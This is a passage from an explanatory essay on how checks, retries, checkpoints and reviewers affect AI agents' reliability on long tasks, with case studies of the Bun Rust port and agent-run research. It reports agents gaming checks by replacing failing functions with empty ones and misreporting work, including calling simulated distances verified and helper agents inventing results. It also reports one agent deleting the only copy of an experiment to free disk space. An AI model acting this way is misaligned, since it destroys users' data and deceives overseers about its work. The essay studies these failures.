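With d at 95% and no false alarms, the odds of an error fall by a factor of 20. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct outputs, they fall by a factor of 18, and the remaining error rate rises only from 0.26% to 0.29%. If it rejects half of all correct outputs, the error rate is still only 0.52%, but each step takes about 2.1 attempts. With unlimited retries, false alarms mostly add time and expense. A checker that rejects correct and incorrect outputs equally often has no effect on the error rate.

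False alarms do more harm when there are no retries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed an agent that fixes reported software problems. Its first attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. When a model judged the attempts and only those it approved went forward, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to offer. (Someone who would rather have no fix than a bad one might still prefer the checked version.)

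The formula also assumes that the checker examines every retry, but some systems replace a rejected answer with the next one unchecked. With the 10% false-alarm rate above, the checker rejects 475 wrong and 950 right outputs in every 10,000. Suppose a retry repairs 10% of the wrong ones, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and spoils 5% of the right ones. Retries then repair 47.5 outputs and spoil 47.5, so the error rate stays the same. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the general condition that replacement helps only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong, times the chance of repairing a wrong answer, exceeds the share that are right, times the chance of spoiling a right one. In its tests on 1,319 questions, the best replacement rule raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, a gain that could be due to chance.

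### Errors that retries can't remove

The traveller who wrote down 12 June by mistake might ask a friend to check her bookings against her notes. The friend would approve the flight, hotel and car because their dates match the notes. Booking everything again wouldn't help, because the friend would still be checking against the wrong date.

Suppose a model makes arithmetic mistakes in 4% of its outputs and misreads a date in 1%, and the checker catches every arithmetic mistake but no misread dates. Of 10,000 outputs, the checker accepts the 9,500 correct ones and the 100 with misread dates. After retries, 1.04% of accepted outputs are wrong, slightly more than the original 1%, because some retries also misread a date. However many retries the model gets, its step horizon stays at 66.

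*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies a similar argument to models that keep generating answers until one passes a check, and separates easy tasks from hard ones. The difference matters because the remaining error rate depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker's catch rate. If a model is right only 10% of the time on a hard step, a checker that catches 95% of wrong answers still leaves 31% of accepted answers wrong, because the model produces nine wrong answers for every right one.

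Adding another checker helps if it catches errors the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 95% of wrong outputs would cut the 5% error rate to about 0.013%, or one in 7,600. Running the same test suite twice on the same program catches no additional errors. Using several models to judge answers falls between these two cases, because the models may disagree about some wrong answers and all accept others.

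### How good are real checkers?

*Proof checkers* such as Lean, Miranda's example of a strict checker, come closest to the ideal. If the checker works as intended, d is 100% for invalid proof steps, and a model that finds a valid step only 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average but introduces no errors. However, Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what its author meant. For example, a proof that a payroll program never pays an employee twice doesn't cover workers on temporary contracts if the formal definition of "employee" leaves them out.

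Software tests check a program's behaviour on particular inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that these tests treat a program as a black box and are less thorough than proof checkers. If no test covers an employee who joined on the 31st, a payroll program might pass every test and still miscalculate that person's pay.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) measured this gap. Two small models, Ornith and Gemma, tried again whenever their programs failed a set of public tests, and their final programs were graded on a separate set of tests. Of the 69 Ornith programs that passed the public tests, 25 failed the final ones, as did 11 of Gemma's 62. In this sample, every program that failed the public tests also failed the final ones.

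Tests may also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a more thorough set of tests to identify the wrong ones. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Perhaps a stronger model's remaining mistakes involve rarer cases that the original tests don't cover. If so, multiplying a new model's error rate by the share of errors that tests missed for an older model would overstate the new system's reliability.

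*A second model* can judge outputs that no program can test, but it may accept the first model's wrong answer. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts made the results slightly worse, because it raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. But on GPQA, a set of science questions, majority verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

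The next table puts these results in terms of the odds formula. It assumes that the original HumanEval tests reject no correct programs.

| Checker and the work it judged | Wrong outputs accepted | Odds of an error divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, Ornith's programs | 39% | 2.6 |
| Public tests, Gemma's programs | 16% | 6.1 |
| Original HumanEval tests, Vicuna-7B's programs | 1.5% | 67 |
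| Original HumanEval tests, GPT-4o's programs | 31% | 3.2 |
| One model judge, MATH-500 answers | 51% | 1.8 |
| Majority of nine verdicts, MATH-500 answers | 53% | 1.8 |

Only one of the six comes near the factor of 20 in the first example, and only with a weak model's output. Dividing the odds of an error by three roughly triples the step horizon, which is useful but far too little to extend a chain from a hundred steps to ten thousand. These results come from short problems and mostly older models, so they don't show how well today's best models would judge each other.

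Even strong models have trouble finding where a long run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in each failed run. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the runs that used a computer terminal. Scout, a much smaller model the researchers trained on such labels, did better. Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on the terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software tasks.

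A judge also needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of coding agents' runs and decide whether each run could no longer recover. It caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's main requirements. Among runs that had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the agent could still have recovered.

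A model reviewing its own work often relies on the same wrong assumption that caused the error. Rahman and colleagues found that, when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. A separate call to the model, with a clear question and only the relevant information, may work better. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, GPT-6 Astra solved chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. When it received only what each step needed and a second call accepted or rejected the result, it solved all 70 chains. With the full history and no check, it solved 67. A gap of three chains is too small to establish a difference, and any improvement could come from the shorter history rather than the check.

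### Evidence that agents ignored

A checker's verdict helps only if the agent responds to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed runs, reports that 68 contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

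The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but only four responses removed even part of the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent soon got stuck in a similar way. A retry that starts from the same false belief doesn't have the fresh chance of success that each retry has in the check-and-retry formula.

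Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs, and that settling the task's requirements at the start could have done so in 67%. These are estimates, because nobody reran the agents with these controls. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation. It placed the start of the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one, though the two labels were defined slightly differently. Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In about 16 runs, a content filter stopped the system, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

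Every run in the study failed, so the study can't show how often agents recover, or whether agents in successful runs ignore evidence just as often. Studies that include successful runs help answer both questions.

### How often do agents recover?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 successful and failed runs by agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. If all the remaining errors were fatal, this would roughly double the step horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors on the desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

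Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a language model judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent completed the task despite a mistake.

| Study | Kind of work | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Desktop programs | 54.8% of errors |
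| Duan and colleagues | Websites | 32.8% of errors |
| Li and Cai | Software tools, with a small model | 18.7% of wrong steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repairs | 72% of runs with a mistake |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal tasks | 19% of runs with a mistake |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much feedback matters. In software repairs, agents overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases but usually completed the task anyway, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem and passing tests confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, so feedback might not explain the whole gap.

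*Failure as a Process* compares 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent corrected. If every failed run also contained an error, agents succeeded in about 27% of the runs with errors. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible.

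This supports the idea that ignoring evidence causes failures, but some of the gap could exist because many agents in failed runs had no chance to respond in time. In those runs, the point of no return came a median of one step after the decisive error, and the first visible sign of the error often appeared after that point.

Recovering from only some errors seems to help very little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. We would expect this if a task needs every step, since one remaining error would make the task fail. These results don't prove that recovery caused the successes, because errors in easy tasks may also be easier to fix.

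### Checkpoints

Checking every step can take a lot of time and computation. The agent can instead save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the work that it can return to, and check several steps at once. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats only the steps since then.

Suppose an agent works in blocks of k steps with an error rate of ε per step, and each check costs as much as c steps. A block passes with chance (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. A task of n steps has n/k blocks, and if the check is perfect,

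average cost = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

If an agent checks a 1,000-step task only at the end, and each step has a 1% error rate, it has to repeat the whole task until it makes no mistakes, which takes about 23 million steps on average. If it checks every ten steps and repeats only the blocks that contain a mistake, it needs about 1,216 steps on average, counting each check as one step. With checks at fixed intervals, the average number of steps grows in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially.

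The best interval between checks balances the work of checking against the work lost to errors. For small error rates, it is about √(c/ε) steps, where ε is the error rate per step and c is the work of one check, measured in steps. If a check takes as much work as one step, the best interval is about ten steps at an error rate of 1% and 100 steps at 0.01%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps and completed 51 of 100 chains correctly without checks. With a checkpoint every four steps, it completed 99 of another 100, using the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain on average instead of 16. But the checker was an ordinary program that could calculate the correct result of each four-step block itself. Few real tasks have such a checker, and a task that has one may not need a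 language model.

If a check misses an error, the next checkpoint will contain it. *Failure as a Process* describes an agent that tried to enter a project's folder at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23. A checkpoint from step 20 would have contained the same mistake, so the agent would have needed to keep a much older one and work out that the mistake happened at step 2.

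Returning to a checkpoint also doesn't help when the plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have done the same thing again.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A checkpoint restores the agent's own files and memory, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or recover data whose only copy is gone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that deleted a database's backup before it had finished moving the data, so there was nothing to restore when the move went wrong.

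Going back can even cause new damage. An agent that returns to a point before it made a payment may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so the bank can recognise and ignore a duplicate. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent writes its request afresh each time and may word it differently, so the second payment can look like a new one. Their 95 runs don't show how common this is, because none of them affected an outside system.

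Checking only the final result can miss such damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build then succeeded, and the run counted as solved.

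An irreversible action has to be checked beforehand. The agent can then revise a proposed payment or deletion as often as necessary, and the check-and-retry formula applies to the proposals. But if the checker accepts a harmful proposal, the resulting action can't be undone. If one proposed deletion in 100 would destroy something important and the checker catches 95% of those, about one accepted deletion in 2,000 will still destroy something important. Keeping a second copy of the data until the task is finished would make most of those mistakes recoverable.

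## Would near-flawless subtasks make much more complex tasks possible?

Once a block of ten steps has passed a check, it can serve as one step in a larger task. If accepted blocks fail less often than single steps do, ten blocks can form a section, which can be checked and joined to other sections in the same way. In principle this could continue without limit, which is the best reason to expect that near-flawless subtasks would make far more complex tasks possible. Meyerson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from MAKER. They suggest that AI systems could handle work that takes a vast number of reliable steps, such as building an aeroplane or paying out a country's social benefits, by dividing it into tiny subtasks.

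### Three levels of checks

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with an error rate of 0.1%. Ten steps make a block, ten blocks make a section, and ten sections make the whole task. Without checks, the task fails 63% of the time.

Now suppose that a checker examines every block, every section and the finished task. It misses 5% of the faulty ones, and the agent redoes whatever the checker rejects. A new block has about a 1% chance of containing an error, so about 0.05% of accepted blocks are faulty, which is half the error rate of a single step. The error rate roughly halves again for sections, and again for the finished task.

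| Level | Steps included | Faulty before the check | Faulty after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 | 0.1% | no check |
| Block | 10 | 0.996% | 0.050% |
| Section | 100 | 0.501% | 0.025% |
| Whole task | 1,000 | 0.252% | 0.013% |

The whole task now fails about once in 7,900 attempts, one-eighth as often as a single step. Redoing the rejected work adds less than 2% to the number of steps, though the task also requires at least 111 checks. With seven more levels, the task would have ten billion steps and fail about once in a million attempts.

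To find out when this works, write e for the error rate of one part, b for the number of parts in a group, and m for the checker's miss rate. When e is small, a group contains an error with a chance of about b × e, and the checker misses a share m of those errors. So

error rate of an accepted group ≈ b × m × e

Each level multiplies the error rate by b × m, so the error rate falls only if b × m is less than one. In the example, b × m is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. With a miss rate of 10%, the error rate would stay at about 0.1% at every level, and with a miss rate of 20% it would double at each level.

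Even at 20%, the 1,000-step task would fail only 0.8% of the time, compared with 63%. The condition matters to someone who wants to keep adding levels, because after seven more doublings and their retries, the task would almost always fail.

A weaker checker can meet the condition if it examines smaller groups. But a group has at least two parts, so a checker that misses half of all errors can't meet the condition at any group size. The model judges of mathematics answers in Iyengar's data were that weak. The original HumanEval tests would meet the condition for GPT-4o's programs only in groups of three or fewer.

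The condition doesn't include e, so the single steps don't have to be nearly flawless. If each step failed 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, the three levels of checks would still bring the failure rate of the whole task down to 1.1%, for about 2.6 times the work. But the approximation becomes inaccurate when errors are common. With groups of ten and a 5% miss rate, an error rate that starts above about 13% grows from level to level. Von Neumann's unreliable machine parts had a similar threshold.

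### What the condition takes for granted

The example assumes that the checker misses 5% of errors at every level. But an error that reaches the section check has got past a block check, so it may be of a kind that checks rarely catch. If the higher checks caught none of the errors that the block checks missed, the whole task would fail 4.9% of the time. To keep the miss rate low, the higher checks have to test for different things, for example by running a whole program instead of rereading its code.

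The calculation also assumes that parts fail independently, that the agent can undo rejected work, and that a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the agent can't produce an acceptable section, the check will keep rejecting its work until time or money runs out.

Another assumption is that ten correct parts make a correct group. Suppose instead that joining correct parts creates a new error with chance c. The error rate of an accepted group is then about m × (b × e + c), and as levels are added, it approaches

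m × c / (1 − b × m)

If joining the parts goes wrong 1% of the time, the error rate in the example settles at 0.1% instead of halving at each level. A task of any size would then fail only about once in a thousand attempts. But this result depends on a checker that catches 95% of joining errors, and a checker that examines each part separately may catch none of them.

Finally, someone has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues assume the steps are already defined and call finding good decompositions an open question. Chen and colleagues say it is also unresolved whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

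### The O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer made a similar argument about human workers in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making an item requires n tasks, and a mistake in any of them lowers the value of the whole item. Output is therefore proportional to the workers' reliabilities multiplied together, much as in the product rule.

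One consequence is that reliable workers end up working together. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and the four available workers are 99%, 99%, 90% and 90% reliable. If each firm hires one worker of each kind, each firm succeeds 89.1% of the time. If one firm hires both of the better workers, it succeeds 98.0% of the time and the other firm succeeds 81.0% of the time, which gives slightly more total output.

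Reliable workers also end up in longer production processes. Suppose the value that each worker adds to a flawless product grows with the square root of the number of tasks. A firm then gets the most value per worker from a process of about 50 tasks if workers make mistakes 1% of the time, and about 500 tasks if they make mistakes 0.1% of the time.

If AI agents become more reliable, this theory predicts that firms will use them for longer processes. It may understate the effect, because Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one careful worker with several careless ones. Voting and checking can make that replacement possible when repeated attempts are cheap. But the theory also assumes that the firm already knows which tasks make up the product and how they fit together.

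### When correct parts make a bad whole

An assistant booking the trip to the wedding might book a flight that lands at 11.30 p.m. and a hire car from a desk that closes at 10 p.m. Both bookings are for the right day and within budget, so each passes its own check, but the traveller is stranded at the airport.

The number of possible clashes of this kind grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, 100 parts form 4,950, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. If each pair clashes once in 10,000 times, a task with ten parts has a clash 0.4% of the time, one with 100 parts 39% of the time, and one with 1,000 parts practically always. Grouping the parts can greatly reduce the number of possible clashes. If parts can clash only with others in their own group of ten, the three-level task has just 4,995 pairs that could clash. But this requires groups that barely affect each other,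 and a task may not divide that way.

A plan can also be wrong even if every part is correct and the parts fit together. An agent might correctly build every feature of a payroll program that the company doesn't need. Other goals are too vague to check the work against. If an employer asks for a "fairer" pay system, no test suite can establish when the work is finished, and the employer may change her mind after seeing a first version.

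Tests of AI agents mostly leave out work that depends on other people. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves a conversation with a person. METR therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would usually give.

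Some tasks may not divide into separately checkable parts, but claims about which tasks these are can become outdated. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued that language models solve multi-step problems largely by matching patterns from their training, so errors make long problems nearly impossible. For example, GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In later tests by Meyerson and colleagues, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly with decomposition and voting.

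### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents took 11 days to produce a version that passed all of Bun's tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

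The work moved up through levels, as in the 1,000-step example. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust and tried it on three files. Up to 64 agents at a time then translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. At this point, none of the code ran yet.

At the next level, agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one *crate* at a time (a crate is a unit that the Rust compiler processes separately). They then got individual commands working, and finally the whole test suite, which contains nearly 1.4 million assertions about Bun's behaviour on Linux. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

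Bun's Rust version copied the Zig version nearly file by file, so the existing design settled most questions about how the parts should fit together. But the Zig version had been a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates. This change caused one of the trickiest problems, because many of the parts depended on each other in circles. Agents had to plan and carry out a separate reorganisation before the crates could compile.

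The agents also found ways to pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make every crate compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. At another point, agents working in the same folder kept undoing each other's changes until he restricted the commands they could use. He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and fixed them by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

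Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, features that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. There may be more that nobody has found. In one case, a line of code both checked a result and did some necessary work. Rust runs such checks in the version developers use for testing but leaves them out of the released program, so the released program skipped the work too.

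The port succeeded partly because not every line had to be right the first time. Each of the 19 regressions broke only part of Bun, and its developers have since fixed them all. Under the product rule, which requires every step to be correct, the port would count as a failure.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should catch them in a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the 19 regressions show he has a point. The tests could not prove the new version was free of bugs, but they could compare it with the old one in more than a million places. That is a good check on a translation but would be a much weaker one on a new program.

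The port also needed more work after it passed the tests. Sumner accepted the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May but was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code was using it by mid-June, which Willison (2026) confirmed independently by finding the names of Rust files inside the program. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the general release on 20 August, along with many new features. In the meantime the team had carried out 11 rounds of security review and missed several announced release dates, which Piirainen criticised in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The new features and other fixes probably took up some of those three months, so the delay doesn't measure how much work the port still needed.

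The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team would need a large budget, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and an extremely robust test suite to repeat it on other software.

### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that had no test suite. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in ways that could make it unreliable. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and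 additional money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, with human help only for logistics. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The checks on individual results also seem to have worked. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent noticed every time.

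The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the starting ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when none worked, concluded that no method of that general kind could.

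These objections were about which experiments the agents chose, so more reliable experiments would not have removed them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had more than 100 hours left. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

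The agents did have checks on the whole paper. A separate AI reviewer read each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it, and the agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The separate reviewer never accepted a paper in about 15 rounds of review. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints and usually gave a milder verdict. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both could have.

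In terms of the three-level example, the top-level check rejected the work, but no retry produced an acceptable version. Even with near-flawless subtasks and a better checker, the agents would still have to respond to a rejection with a better plan.

### How much do the checks explain?

The two projects had very different checks, as the table shows.

| | Bun port | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
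| Goal | Same behaviour as an existing program | A new answer worth publishing |
| Checks on parts | Compiler and two AI reviewers per change | Main agent checked its helpers' results |
| Checks on the whole | Over a million assertions | AI reviews of each draft |
| Response to a failed check | Agents fixed the fault and ran the test again | Agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Human role during the work | Sumner watched and changed the instructions | Technical fixes, more time and a request for clearer writing |
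| Outcome | 19 known regressions, since fixed | Both papers rejected |

A failed software test shows which behaviour is wrong, and the agent can run it again after every change. A reviewer who calls an experiment unconvincing leaves the agent to work out what would be convincing. This probably explains part of the difference in outcome, but Sumner also had a newer model, a far larger budget and the experience of having written Bun himself. He corrected the agents whenever they went wrong, while Kirgis and colleagues avoided giving advice about the research.

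An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the kind of task also matters. In that experiment, an agent with a similar setup and the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app by itself. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the data question to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. It used more realistic data but again chose experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

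This evidence comes from only two research questions, and stronger models have come out since. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They published the reviews and much of the other material so that others can judge.

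Better agents might still need a person to step in. METR warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs may not halve the human work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. Sumner could recognise his agents' failures by reading their output, but a flaw in a research plan may take an expert days to find.

If an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, agents could use it to check drafts and developers could use it to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether they already have such a reviewer. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Sending the original authors' papers to the same AI reviewers would be a simple first test.
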